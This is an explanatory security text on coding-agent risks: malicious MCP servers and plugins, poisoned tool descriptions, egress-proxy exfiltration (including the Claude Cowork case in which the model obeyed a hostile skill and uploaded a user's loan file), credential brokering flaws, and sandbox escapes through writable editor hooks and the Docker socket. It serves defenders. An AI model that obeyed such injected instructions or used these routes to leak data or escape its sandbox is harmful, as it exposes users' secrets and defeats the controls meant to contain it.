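| Skill (instructions plus scripts) | The scripts usually run through the shell or code runner | Whatever the tool that runs the scripts can read | Through an update |

Products use the word "plugin" for different things. Hermes Agent plugins belong in the first row. A Claude Code plugin is mainly a package of the other kinds, plus hooks that often run as separate shell commands.

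Skills also differ in where their code runs. If a skill's scripts run through the shell, a sandbox around the shell confines them. But in Hermes Agent, loading a skill can run Python code inside the harness, so Nous Research tells users to read a skill's scripts as well as its description. A skill's written instructions are also a risk, because the user installs them for the model to follow. A model that has learned to distrust tool output has little reason to distrust a skill, just as Claude had little reason to refuse the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

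A remote server can't open files on the laptop, but it receives whatever the model writes into requests to it. If the agent in the running example put the cloud key into a search query for the issue tracker, the tracker's operator would have the key.

### What the protocol separates

MCP defines the roles of host, client and server. The host is the harness. The client is a component inside it that connects to exactly one server, so a harness with two servers has two clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) places the most trust in the harness, which holds the whole conversation, decides which servers may connect and asks the user for consent. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

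These rules apply to the messages that pass through the protocol and don't limit what a local server's process does on the laptop. The database server in the example receives only queries through MCP, but its process can open the cloud key, the settings of other servers and any conversation logs the harness saves to disk. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP relies on each server, or the environment around it, to enforce limits on file access. The approval prompt for a tool call doesn't enforce them either. It shows the user the tool's arguments, but the server's process has the same disk access whatever they are.

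The model can also carry information from one server to another, because the harness puts every server's results into the same context. A hostile issue in the tracker might lead the model to query the database and post the answer as a comment. The two servers never communicate directly, and each does only what the model requested.

### Clean code, hostile content

Auditing a connector's code can't establish whether the content it later returns will be safe. Companies already know how to review third-party code by reading the source, verifying the publisher's signature and pinning the version. These checks would find no fault in the GitHub connector in Anthropic's example, which passes on a poisoned README (the text file that introduces a project). The connector works as intended when it returns the file's contents, which a stranger wrote.

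The issue tracker in the running example is in the same position, because its operator is honest and its code is sound, but one of its issues is hostile. The local database server could be too, if the database stores messages from customers.

A carelessly written tool server can run hostile content as code. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes search-solodit-mcp, a server for searching public vulnerability reports that fetched data from an outside service and passed it to a function that runs text as code. Anyone who controlled that data might have been able to run code on the developer's machine. The model would only have to request a report, not follow any injected instruction.

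### Tool descriptions enter the context too

A server can put text in front of the model before the agent has called any of the server's tools. The harness requests a list of tools from each server and receives a name, a description and an argument schema for each one. It adds these to the context so that the model can choose a tool and fill in its arguments. In Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research, tool schemas are part of the system prompt, which vendors intend models to trust most. An attacker who controls a server can therefore get an instruction to the model through the description of a tool that the agent never uses.

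Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes all of these labels as hints, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The harness should assume by default that an unlabeled tool can make changes, that those changes may be destructive, and that the tool may contact outside systems. An approval gate that skips its prompt for "read-only" tools trusts the server's author to have labeled them correctly. With an unfamiliar server, it is safer to let labels add approval prompts but never remove them.

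### When approval goes out of date

A developer who installs a local server can read its code and pin it to an exact version, so that it doesn't change without a new decision. But as Anthropic notes, the operator of a remote server can change the server's behaviour at any time, so the developer's earlier decision to trust it may no longer apply.

MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, and a harness can subscribe to notices of these changes, which is useful when a service adds a feature. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes how an attacker could abuse this. The server offers a harmless tool description when the user approves it and a hostile one later. The harness loads the new text without asking again, and a model that follows it may leak a private login key. Schneider cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not ask for approval again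 when descriptions changed, though some may now. A harness can store the approved descriptions and ask again when one changes, but this doesn't help if the server changes only its answers.

Local software can also become malicious through an update. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes postmark-mcp, a published server that handled messages. Fifteen versions were clean before an update in 2025 began sending message data to an unauthorised address. A developer who had pinned any of those fifteen versions would have avoided the theft. In MCPoison, a flaw from the same year, agents built into code editors continued to trust a tool configuration the user had approved, even after someone changed the program it launched. Approval is only meaningful if it applies to a particular program and version, not just to a name in a settings file.

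A pinned server misses security fixes, so the developer has to review new versions regularly. Pinning a component also may not pin its dependencies. Plugins in Hermes Agent, for example, share one Python environment, so installing one plugin can change the version of a library that another uses, unless the developer has pinned that library too.

### What a server can do by lying

Rostamzadeh and colleagues' study, from August 2026, measures how agents cope with a server that starts manipulating its answers partway through a session. The server returns the unaltered answer *r*ₜ to call *t* while *t* < *N*, where *N* is a chosen number of calls, and an altered version *A*(*r*ₜ) from then on. The researchers built 360 tasks from nine kinds of manipulation in four areas: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and managing code repositories. They tested six models and counted only sessions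 in which the agent received a manipulated answer.

The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these sessions, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. The average combines very different results:

- When the server withheld data, it succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.
- When it returned genuine data about the wrong item, such as another company's share price, it succeeded 80% to 95% of the time.
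- When it tried in a single step to get the agent to reveal secrets from outside the task, it succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time.
- When it gathered secrets in small pieces over several calls, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-5 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The first result is expected because no model can report data it never receives. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which manipulations the researchers chose and is a poor estimate of the risk from any particular server. The contrast between false data and attempted theft is more informative. Vendors train models to resist instructions in tool output, but an incorrect share price contains no instruction, and the agent has no second source to check it against.

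The low theft rates are reassuring only for a remote or sandboxed server, because the attacker in this experiment could do nothing except alter answers. A malicious local server running outside a sandbox can open the file containing the cloud key itself, so its author doesn't need to persuade the agent to hand over the key.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase lowers the agent's guard. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't measure how the timing of the switch affects the attack's success, leaving that to future work. The delay clearly helps an attacker get past a reviewer who tries a server a few times before approving it. With a local server, a reviewer who reads the source code might find the switch.

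SHIELD, a defence tested in the same study, learns what a server's answers normally look like and blocks later answers that deviate. It cut the attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7% and wrongly flagged 7.7% of legitimate answers. In repository management, the area closest to the running example, the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. This kind of defence also needs a period of legitimate answers to learn from, so a server that is malicious from its first answer could corrupt the baseline.

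### Flaws in honest servers

Most server authors probably mean no harm, but flaws in their code can still give an attacker access. Two 2026 studies searched for such flaws on a large scale.

In May, Hou and colleagues published MCP-BiFlow, a program that reads a server's source code and traces data from the agent's requests to dangerous operations, such as running a command, and from outside content to the answers that the model will read. The researchers collected 63,639 distinct code repositories from public registries and kept 15,452 that appeared to contain MCP servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. MCP-BiFlow reported 549 groups of suspected flaws in 424 servers. The researchers reviewed these manually and confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers. Of these, 111 allowed code execution, five allowed unsafe database queries and two let a requester direct the server's network requests.

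That is about one server in 178, but the true share is probably higher because the reviewers applied strict criteria and the program can't follow every style of code. The program found 30 of 32 already public flaws in MCP servers, while the best of four other scanners found 11, so ordinary scanning would miss many of these problems. One confirmed flaw was in a text-editing server whose tool for viewing files and folders built a shell command from the path it received. A user who approved a request to view a folder could have been approving an arbitrary command.

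In their October study, Huang and colleagues looked at servers that expose files beyond their stated purpose. Let *Reach*(*t*) be everything an attacker can make tool *t* read or write by influencing its arguments, and let *B*(*t*) be the access that the tool's description and set-up justify. The tool is flawed if *Reach*(*t*) includes anything outside *B*(*t*). For example, a tool for committing changes to one project does not need to read a login key elsewhere on the disk.

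The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that they could install and run. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although their main purpose was something else. That access isn't necessarily a flaw, because a server that stores an agent's memories, for instance, has to save them somewhere.

For stronger evidence, they planted fake credentials outside the area each suspect tool should need and ran three tests. Without a sandbox, the attack had to work, usually by returning the fake credentials. Inside a sandbox, an ordinary request had to succeed and the attack had to fail. They confirmed 150 cases that met all three conditions. In 38 of them, the server's code already checked file paths, but the attack got past the check.

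In these 150 cases, a sandbox could block the attack without breaking the tool's normal use, at least for the request tested. The researchers counted a case only if the sandbox stopped the attack, so the result doesn't show that sandboxes stop every attack. A language model helped draft the limits for each tool, and the researchers didn't measure how accurate those limits were. Neither study measures how often an agent would make the harmful request, so the counts describe weaknesses in servers, not successful attacks on users.

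Even a well-known publisher can release code with security flaws. Huang and colleagues analyse two published flaws in the Git server from Anthropic, the company that created MCP. Both could expose files outside the chosen project, including private login keys, through ordinary tool results. Anthropic fixed one in version 2025.9.25 by removing the affected tool, and the other in version 2026.1.14 by handing the operation to Git's own command, which rejects files outside the project. A developer who pinned the server before January 2026 and never updated it would still have at least one of these flaws.

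### A separate sandbox for each server

The strongest way to limit a local server's code is to run it in its own sandbox. In the running example, the developer could allow the database server only to read its own program files and connect to the database. A malicious author, or an attacker who found a flaw in the server, could then misuse the database but not read the cloud key. A single sandbox around the whole agent would also protect the key if the key stayed outside, but each server could still read the credentials of every other server in the sandbox.

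Giving each server its own sandbox takes work because someone has to find out which files and connections the server needs. Some servers must also communicate with other programs on the laptop, which is one reason Anthropic runs Cowork's local servers outside its virtual machine. Huang and colleagues suggest extending MCP so that each tool declares the folders it needs. The harness could show the declaration to the user and have the operating system enforce it. A malicious author could still ask for the whole home directory, but the user would see the request before approving the server.

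With a remote server, the developer can only limit the data the agent sends and the rights of the token that the server receives.

### Why filtering the environment doesn't contain a plugin

Programs often receive credentials through named values called environment variables. By default, a child process inherits all of its parent's variables, so a database server might receive the model provider's key without needing it. Nous Research's Hermes Agent therefore passes local MCP servers only a short list of harmless variables, such as the user's name and language, plus any that the user has configured for that server. It also removes strings that look like credentials from a server's error messages before the model reads them.

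This is worth doing, because a server can't leak a variable it never received. But the filter applies only to variables, so the database server can still open the file that holds the cloud key in the running example.

The filter offers even less protection against a plugin inside the harness. The harness keeps the model provider's key in its own memory because it needs the key to query the model. It leaves the key out of the copy of the environment it gives each server, but a plugin runs in the same process as the harness and can read the key from memory. The operating system assigns permissions to processes, so it cannot let the harness read the key while forbidding the plugin to do so. A malicious plugin could also alter the filter, which is code in the same process.

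Nous Research says that filtering reduces casual theft but "is not containment", and relies on users to review plugins before installing them. A sandbox around the whole process keeps a plugin away from the rest of the laptop, but not from credentials that the harness holds inside the sandbox. Protecting those credentials requires keeping them out of the process, for example by having a separate program add them to approved requests after the requests leave the sandbox.

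Skills can expose secrets that the filter would otherwise withhold. A skill for Hermes Agent can declare the variables and credential files it needs, and once the user loads the skill, the harness makes them available to the terminal and code runner, even if the terminal runs in a container. Many skills need this access to work, but any code in the container can then read those credentials and try to send them out. Nous Research refuses such requests for the agent's own infrastructure keys, but a user who loads a skill is also deciding to share any other secrets it declares.

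### Review before installation, inspection afterwards

Review can only work if users see what they are installing. A Model Context Protocol proposal warns that some applications let users install local servers with one click, which can run commands they never see. It recommends showing the full command and asking for consent first. This helps developers who can read the command, but the command may only name a package, whose code they would also have to read.

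Hermes Agent scans skills for suspicious content and warns about installed packages with known compromised versions. Both checks help, but the scan only looks for patterns and the warnings cover only attacks that someone has already reported. For remote tools outside its own reviewed directory, Anthropic recommends a trial with fake data in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage. A server that starts behaving maliciously only after the trial would still pass, so the developer should keep limiting its access afterwards.

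Returned content has to be inspected for as long as the agent uses the server, because each response may contain something new. Anthropic recommends scanning the results of network tools as rigorously as web pages, even for tools it trusts. A scanner may detect the instruction in a poisoned README, but it is much less likely to detect a false database record, which looks like any other record. In the running example, the developer can check the agent's repair by running the test, but to check the database server's report, they would have to query the database without that server.

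## How can data leave an isolated agent through permitted network access?

Suppose the developer puts the whole agent in a microVM, including the plugin and the database server, and leaves the cloud key on the host. The agent can still read the project's private source code and query the database, and it needs some network access to do its job. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for the cloud platform Vercel, points out that hostile code in this position doesn't need to escape the microVM. If nothing restricts outgoing traffic, it can send anything it can read to any server on the internet.

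Egress controls restrict where a sandboxed program may send data. They could have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but they are much less effective when the data goes to a service the agent is supposed to use.

### How an egress proxy decides

A proxy or firewall enforces these rules. It should run outside the sandbox so that code running as root inside the sandbox can't switch it off. Vercel Sandbox, which runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, runs its firewall on the host. Linux redirects the sandbox's outgoing TCP connections, which carry most internet traffic, to the firewall. It also redirects DNS queries, which look up the numeric address behind a name. This works whatever proxy settings the programs use.

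In the running example, suppose the model follows the instructions in the hostile issue and runs a program that tries to upload source code to the attacker's server. The program first looks up the server's name, but the firewall blocks the query because the name isn't on the developer's list of permitted domains. If the program already has the server's numeric address, it can skip the lookup and try to connect. The firewall then checks the address, along with the hostname that programs send unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. No rule permits either, so the firewall refuses the connection by default.

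If the program connects to a permitted domain, the firewall normally passes the encrypted traffic through without reading it, but the developer can have it decrypt requests to selected domains. Vercel creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and adds it to the sandbox's trusted certificates, so programs accept the firewall in place of the real service. The firewall can then check each request's method, path and headers before it opens a second encrypted connection to the service.

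| What the proxy checks | What this reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric address | The machine that would receive the data | Which of several services at that address the program wants |
| Hostname | The service that the program names | The account, the function and the content |
| Decrypted request | The function, the credential and the content | Whether the content includes a disguised secret, and what the service later does with it |

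Many unrelated services can share one IP address. Docker's Docker Sandboxes product also runs coding agents in microVMs. In November 2026, Docker added a note to its help text about the limits of hostname blocking when a permitted host and a blocked host share an address. Decrypting traffic reveals the most, but it also exposes every password and private document in that traffic to the proxy, and some programs reject substitute certificates.

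Even a simple list of permitted domains is easy to enforce incorrectly. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that the "Sandbox" mode in Amazon's service for running agents still allowed DNS queries. Data can be sent out in the domain name being looked up, and a stolen key takes up little space. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports that the filter in Claude Code releases 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 could approve a hostname that seemed to match a permitted domain while the operating system connected to another host.

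By default, a Vercel sandbox can reach the entire public internet, which makes it incomplete by the standard in Tuttle's title. Customers can set a stricter policy.

### How files left Claude Cowork

Data can get out even when the filter works correctly and the list of allowed domains is short. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, the company's own API (the service through which other programs use Claude) turned out to be a way to get data out of Cowork's virtual machine. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the virtual machine could reach only a few domains, to protect users against injections that steal data. But Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so the API was on the list.

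PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack. A user connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork, then uploaded a document that posed as a skill, like those people share online. The document contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions and used the attacker's key to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file service. The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist.

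The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. It arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route after a user uploaded a hostile integration guide. The two demonstrations show that data could leave this way, but not how often such an attack would succeed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged that report but not fixed the problem.

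Anthropic later wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," but in the same article it identified the proxy as the component that failed. Both descriptions are fair, because the proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. Testing whether the proxy followed that rule would not have found the problem.

### What a permitted domain allows

Anthropic had treated its list of permitted domains as places that were safe to contact. It now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function the domain offers. Anthropic had permitted its own API so that Claude could answer, but this also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

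The original proxy allowed any request to a permitted destination. The fix is a new proxy that also checks the credential on requests to Anthropic's API. It accepts only the token that Cowork gave to the virtual machine for that session, so it rejects requests that carry the attacker's key. The agent may still be able to upload a file with that token, but the file should stay within the user's own account. The new proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

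Anthropic says it put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request, while the virtual machine has the information about where the request came from. That is a good reason not to check requests on the servers, but it doesn't rule out checking them on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine. Code that gained root rights in the virtual machine, as in the SharedRoot attack, might be able to interfere with a proxy inside it.

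The developer in the running example faces the same problem with the site that hosts the project's code. The agent may need to download from the site, which also accepts uploads to any repository, including one that belongs to the attacker. If the proxy accepts only the developer's token, the agent can't log in to the attacker's account, but it can still post anywhere public that the developer can write, such as in a comment on the hostile issue. To prevent that, the developer also has to restrict which of the site's functions the agent can use, for example by letting it read issues but not post comments.

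Restricting which functions of a service an agent can use requires decrypting its traffic and writing detailed rules for each service. When fixed rules aren't enough, Vercel can forward selected requests to a proxy that the customer runs, with a token identifying the sandbox that sent them. The proxy can remove sensitive fields or check whether a user may perform the operation. Someone still has to write those checks, and a check that looks for secrets in the content relies on the same kind of judgement as an injection filter.

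### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

Agents often need services that require a password or key. If the key is in a file or an environment variable, every program in the sandbox can read it, and anyone who steals it can keep using it after the sandbox stops. Credential brokering keeps the key outside the sandbox and has a proxy attach it to approved requests.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes keep a service's key from the agent. The developer stores the key on the host, usually in the operating system's keychain, and the agent receives only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to the service, a proxy on the host intercepts it, replaces the authentication header with one that contains the real key, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The proxy doesn't add keys to unencrypted requests.

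Other vendors offer similar arrangements. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes one for the company's own sandboxes, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions credential injection in sandboxes from Cloudflare and Vercel. Anthropic also says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the sandbox a credential with narrower rights.

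Fixing a failing test rarely requires a cloud key, and the developer shouldn't make one available through the proxy unless the agent needs it. Suppose the agent does need it because the test reads a file from the company's cloud storage. The developer stores the key on the host and configures the proxy to attach it to requests for the cloud provider's API. If the model follows the instructions in the hostile issue to find the key and send it out, it finds only the placeholder. Even if it posts the placeholder in a public comment, the attacker gains nothing.

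Brokering does not stop the agent from misusing the key's authority during the session. An injected instruction could make the model request other private files from the cloud provider or delete them. These requests go to the right destination, so the proxy adds the key to them. The attacker is still worse off than with a stolen key, because every request must pass through the agent and the access ends with the session.

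How much an attacker can misuse the key depends on what it allows. An attacker can do little with a key that can only read one storage folder. A key that can create other keys is poorly suited to brokering, because the provider might return a new, usable key to the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can also limit an injected credential to certain paths and methods, so that code can submit results to a service but not read anything else there.

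Docker makes the same compromise with SSH keys, which developers use to log in to remote machines and code hosts. Programs in the sandbox can have the host sign data with a key but can't copy the key itself. Logging in requires only a signature, so a hijacked agent could still log in wherever the network rules let it connect.

Secrets can also come back in a reply, for instance when a service's error message repeats the headers it received. Docker's proxy searches each reply for keys that the developer has set up as "custom secrets" and masks them, including in several common encodings. Docker warns that this can't catch every form, such as a secret that the service splits across fields.

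### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker that holds the real keys and decides where to send them is part of the trusted computing base. On 30 November 2026, Docker released a fix for a flaw in its broker, CVE-2026-136998. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, reports that a third-party kit could take a developer's keys after the developer approved it once in good faith. A kit is a packaged agent configuration that declares which services the agent needs keys for and which domains should receive them, and the developer approves both.

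Docker Sandboxes recorded the approved domains but never checked them again. When the agent sent a request, the software checked only that the developer had approved a key for that service, then sent the key to whichever domains the current version of the kit listed. A malicious update could therefore list the attacker's server. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the developer would have seen no new prompt. The log showed a permitted connection but did not record that the proxy had added a key. The same mistake occurred in MCPoison, where approval of a name remained valid after what the name referred to had changed.

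The approval system has had the flaw since it was introduced in version 0.43.0 on 15 September, and version 0.55.0 fixes it. No one has reported an attack that used it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) gives Docker's severity score as 5.6 out of 10, while Kennedy's score on the same scale is 6.9. The scores differ because only Kennedy's counts the damage to the account that the stolen key opens. Attackers steal keys to do that damage, so Kennedy's score is the better guide for a developer.

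SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. Replacing keys only in that case is too lenient, because Docker's log didn't record the event that would have been suspicious. Anyone who ran an updated kit from an untrusted source in those eleven weeks has reason to replace the keys that kit could use. Stored keys are also available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so one malicious kit could have taken a key the developer used for other projects.

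### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 13 October that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let data get past the firewall's list of permitted domains. By exploiting how servers check digital certificates, an agent could get a permitted server to contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server, so its firewall allowed the traffic.

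Vercel told AIR that it needed time to develop a fix, which was not available when Smalley's report appeared. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out. Until such a flaw is fixed, the safest response for a customer with sensitive data is to remove network access while untrusted code runs, or at least to permit access only to servers that have no reason to contact other servers.

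When it announced a $1 million challenge for hackers to break its sandbox, Vercel had warned that isolation holds only if both the microVM and the host's network controls hold. Neither the Docker flaw nor the Vercel flaw required an escape from the virtual machine. A developer who relies on egress control therefore has to trust the proxy as much as the hypervisor, and update it as promptly. Brokering also puts many keys in one place, so a single flaw can expose all of them. It is still safer than leaving keys in the sandbox, where a hostile program can read them without exploiting a flaw.

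### How much access does a coding agent need?

A coding agent may need a package registry to install libraries, websites for documentation and a code host to fetch the project. If Claude Code runs entirely inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the list of allowed domains must also include the model provider's API and, for users who sign in with an account, two more Anthropic domains. Anthropic warns that data the agent can read can still leak under any isolation method that allows network access.

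A package registry can give data a way out of the sandbox, even though agents mostly download from it, because the registry is itself a program with flaws and often has wider network access than the sandbox. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models, the escape route went through a package server that the sandbox was allowed to use, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026).

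Changing the access rules during a task can reduce the exposure. Vercel suggests starting with full internet access to install dependencies, blocking it before untrusted code runs, and reopening it to send out results once the user approves. Docker Sandboxes similarly lets a kit request a credential only for installation, and the proxy stops attaching it before the agent starts. This suits the running example because the developer probably knows which libraries the project uses, but it is less convenient when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another one. The installation phase also has to be trustworthy, since packages can run code during installation. A stranger's branch that the developer is testing may have added a malicious package to the project's requirements.

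The main choices for the sandbox compare as follows.

| Network access | What the agent can do | What an injected instruction could send out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Edit the code and run tests with libraries already installed | Nothing directly from the sandbox |
| A short list | Also install libraries, read selected documentation and use the code host | Anything the agent can read, if a permitted service offers a way to pass it on |
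| Broad access without secrets | Use anything on the public internet | Everything in the sandbox, which should therefore contain only public material |

If a private project's test needs no outside service, the developer should install the libraries first and then run the agent's code with no network access. The harness still has to reach the model and the issue tracker, so this works best when those connections are separate from the code the agent runs. The tracker connection also needs its own limits.

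When a task needs outside services, a short list of allowed domains is the practical choice. The list is most useful when each entry also restricts which accounts and functions the agent can use, as Cowork's API access now does. Without those restrictions, even ten domains may offer an attacker more routes than the developer could review.

Broad network access suits an agent working on open-source code, which anyone can already read. An agent counts as "without secrets" only if it has neither keys nor private data. In the running example, this would rule out the private source code and the database, and the agent could do very little of the task without them. An agent with broad access can also attack other people's systems, or probe the company's internal network unless the firewall blocks private addresses.

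None of these settings would stop the signing-key swap that Bouras and colleagues describe, because the change leaves the sandbox when the developer accepts it.

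## How can files written inside a sandbox cause code to run outside it?

A file that the agent writes can do harm before the developer accepts it. Suppose the agent in the running example works in a microVM that has no network access and shares only the project folder with the host. The cloud key stays on the host. The hostile issue leads the model to add a task to the code editor's settings, which the microVM permits because those settings are in the project folder. When the developer next opens the project, the editor reads the settings on the host and runs the task under the developer's account. The task can read the cloud key and send it anywhere, because neither the microVM nor its firewall restricts the editor.

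The sandbox enforced its rules throughout, but its designers assumed that an agent confined to the project folder could not affect anything outside it. Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security argue that a sandbox must account for what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. They found that most designs failed to account for the third.

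### Pillar Security's seven findings

In July 2026 Pillar published seven ways to get past the sandboxes of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Antigravity and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Pillar sorted the seven into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Product | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profile that allows whatever it does not forbid | Antigravity | Operating-system features could run code outside the sandbox | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
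| Project configuration that works as code | Cursor | The editor ran hook commands from a file the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0; severity 8.5 out of 10 |
| Project configuration that works as code | Cursor | A Python extension ran an interpreter the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Project configuration that works as code | Cursor | Git settings in an unexpected place escaped the sandbox's path rules | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
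| Project configuration that works as code | Antigravity | The host ran a task the agent had defined | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| A list of safe commands that checks only names | Codex CLI | A "safe" Git command could write files | Fixed in version 0.95.0; high severity |
| A privileged local service | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | The agent could have Docker act for it outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; the Gemini CLI team called it documented |

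Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load or treat as safe. That describes the four configuration flaws well but fits the others less well, since the Antigravity profile left a direct way out of the sandbox and the Docker flaw involved requests to a running service.

Pillar sells software that records which files an agent wrote and which programs later acted on them, so it benefits if customers think the problem is serious. But the vendors' responses support its findings. Cursor fixed all four flaws that affected it, and Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid. The study doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed. In the published demonstrations of the hook and Docker flaws, the user's own prompt told the agent what to do. An attacker using a hostile issue would also have to get the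 model to obey it. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that the security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in the year.

Google lowered the severity rating of both Antigravity flaws, reasoning that an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a hostile repository. Google did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

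Google's argument is somewhat persuasive when the whole repository is hostile, because the repository's author could include a harmful task file directly, without an agent. But in the running example, the repository belongs to the developer, and only the issue comes from a stranger. Attackers also try to get developers to open hostile projects. Two months before Pillar's study, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) of Google described in *Beyond source code* a malicious task file packaged as a coding challenge. The scripts it downloaded strongly resembled those in campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea. The file went undetected for several days on VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning files with many antivirus products.

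### Project settings that run commands

The Cursor hook flaw came from a feature designed to run commands. For compatibility, Cursor also ran the hooks in a project's Claude Code settings, including those triggered at the end of the agent's turn. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that versions before 3.0.0 could run these commands with the user's privileges and without dedicated approval. A confined agent could therefore write a hook that Cursor would run on the host when the turn ended.

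Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, blames how vendors treat compatibility features. A vendor may guard its own product's settings folder but forget that the product also applies settings written for another product. Cohen recommends an approval prompt that names both the command and the file it came from. A stronger fix is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's shell commands, which would protect even a user who approves every prompt.

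Claude Code now asks the developer to trust a folder before it reads the folder's settings. This doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may write the dangerous file later, in a folder the developer has already approved.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra group the relevant files by whether they execute commands, instruct the agent, connect it to services or extend the editor. These are the main kinds for the developer in the running example.

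| Kind of file | What acts on it, and when | Access the agent should have |
|---|---|---|
| Editor settings, tasks and container definitions | The editor, when the developer opens the project or rebuilds its container | Read-only |
| Git hooks and settings | Git or the editor's Git extension, during routine operations | Read-only |
| Python environments and other installed tools | The editor's extensions, when they look for an interpreter | Writable only in a copy that the host never uses |
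| Agent settings, hooks and lists of MCP servers | The harness, at start-up or at fixed moments in a session | Read-only |
| Instruction files and skills | The model, in every session that loads them | Read-only, unless the task is to edit them |
| Workflow files for automated builds | The code host's servers, after the developer uploads the change | Read-only |
| Source code, tests, build scripts and dependency lists | The build system, package manager or test runner | Writable where the task requires it |

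The files in the last row can't all be read-only, because the agent has to change code to fix the test. But a test runner executes the code the agent wrote, so the developer should run the repaired test inside the sandbox first and on the host only after reading the change.

Making the other files read-only is hard because vendors usually identify them by name or location. Git can keep its data in a folder with a different name from the usual one, and Cursor's path rules didn't cover that case. Lisichkin (2026) reports in *A time bomb in .vscode* that Antigravity's file-writing tools refused to write to Git's folder or to several sensitive paths in the editor's settings folder, yet the agent could still write a task that the host ran. A list of protected files has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands. Its author has to know every file that some program on the laptop will treat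 as an instruction, and installing an editor extension can add another.

### Services that act for the agent

A sandbox profile limits what the agent's process can ask the kernel to do, but not what other programs do at the agent's request. Developers' laptops run many background services, including databases, build services and phone emulators. When the agent sends a request to a service outside the sandbox, the service acts with its own permissions, which is the confused deputy problem Hardy described.

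Docker is the most powerful common example. Its background service manages containers, and programs give it instructions through a socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a post about a sandbox tool of that name, describes socket access as equivalent to root access on the host. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the service, because the service can share any folder on the host with a container.

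Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reported the same weakness to the makers of Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three used default-deny profiles on macOS, but an agent in any of them could use Docker Desktop to read and change the user's entire home folder if network access was turned on. In the running example, that folder contains the cloud key.

The three vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to issue a CVE number. It said Codex blocks local sockets unless the user's active profile allows them, so the default configuration is not exposed. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Cohen and colleagues list the finding as fixed in their summary,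 but Lisichkin reports that only Cursor fixed it.

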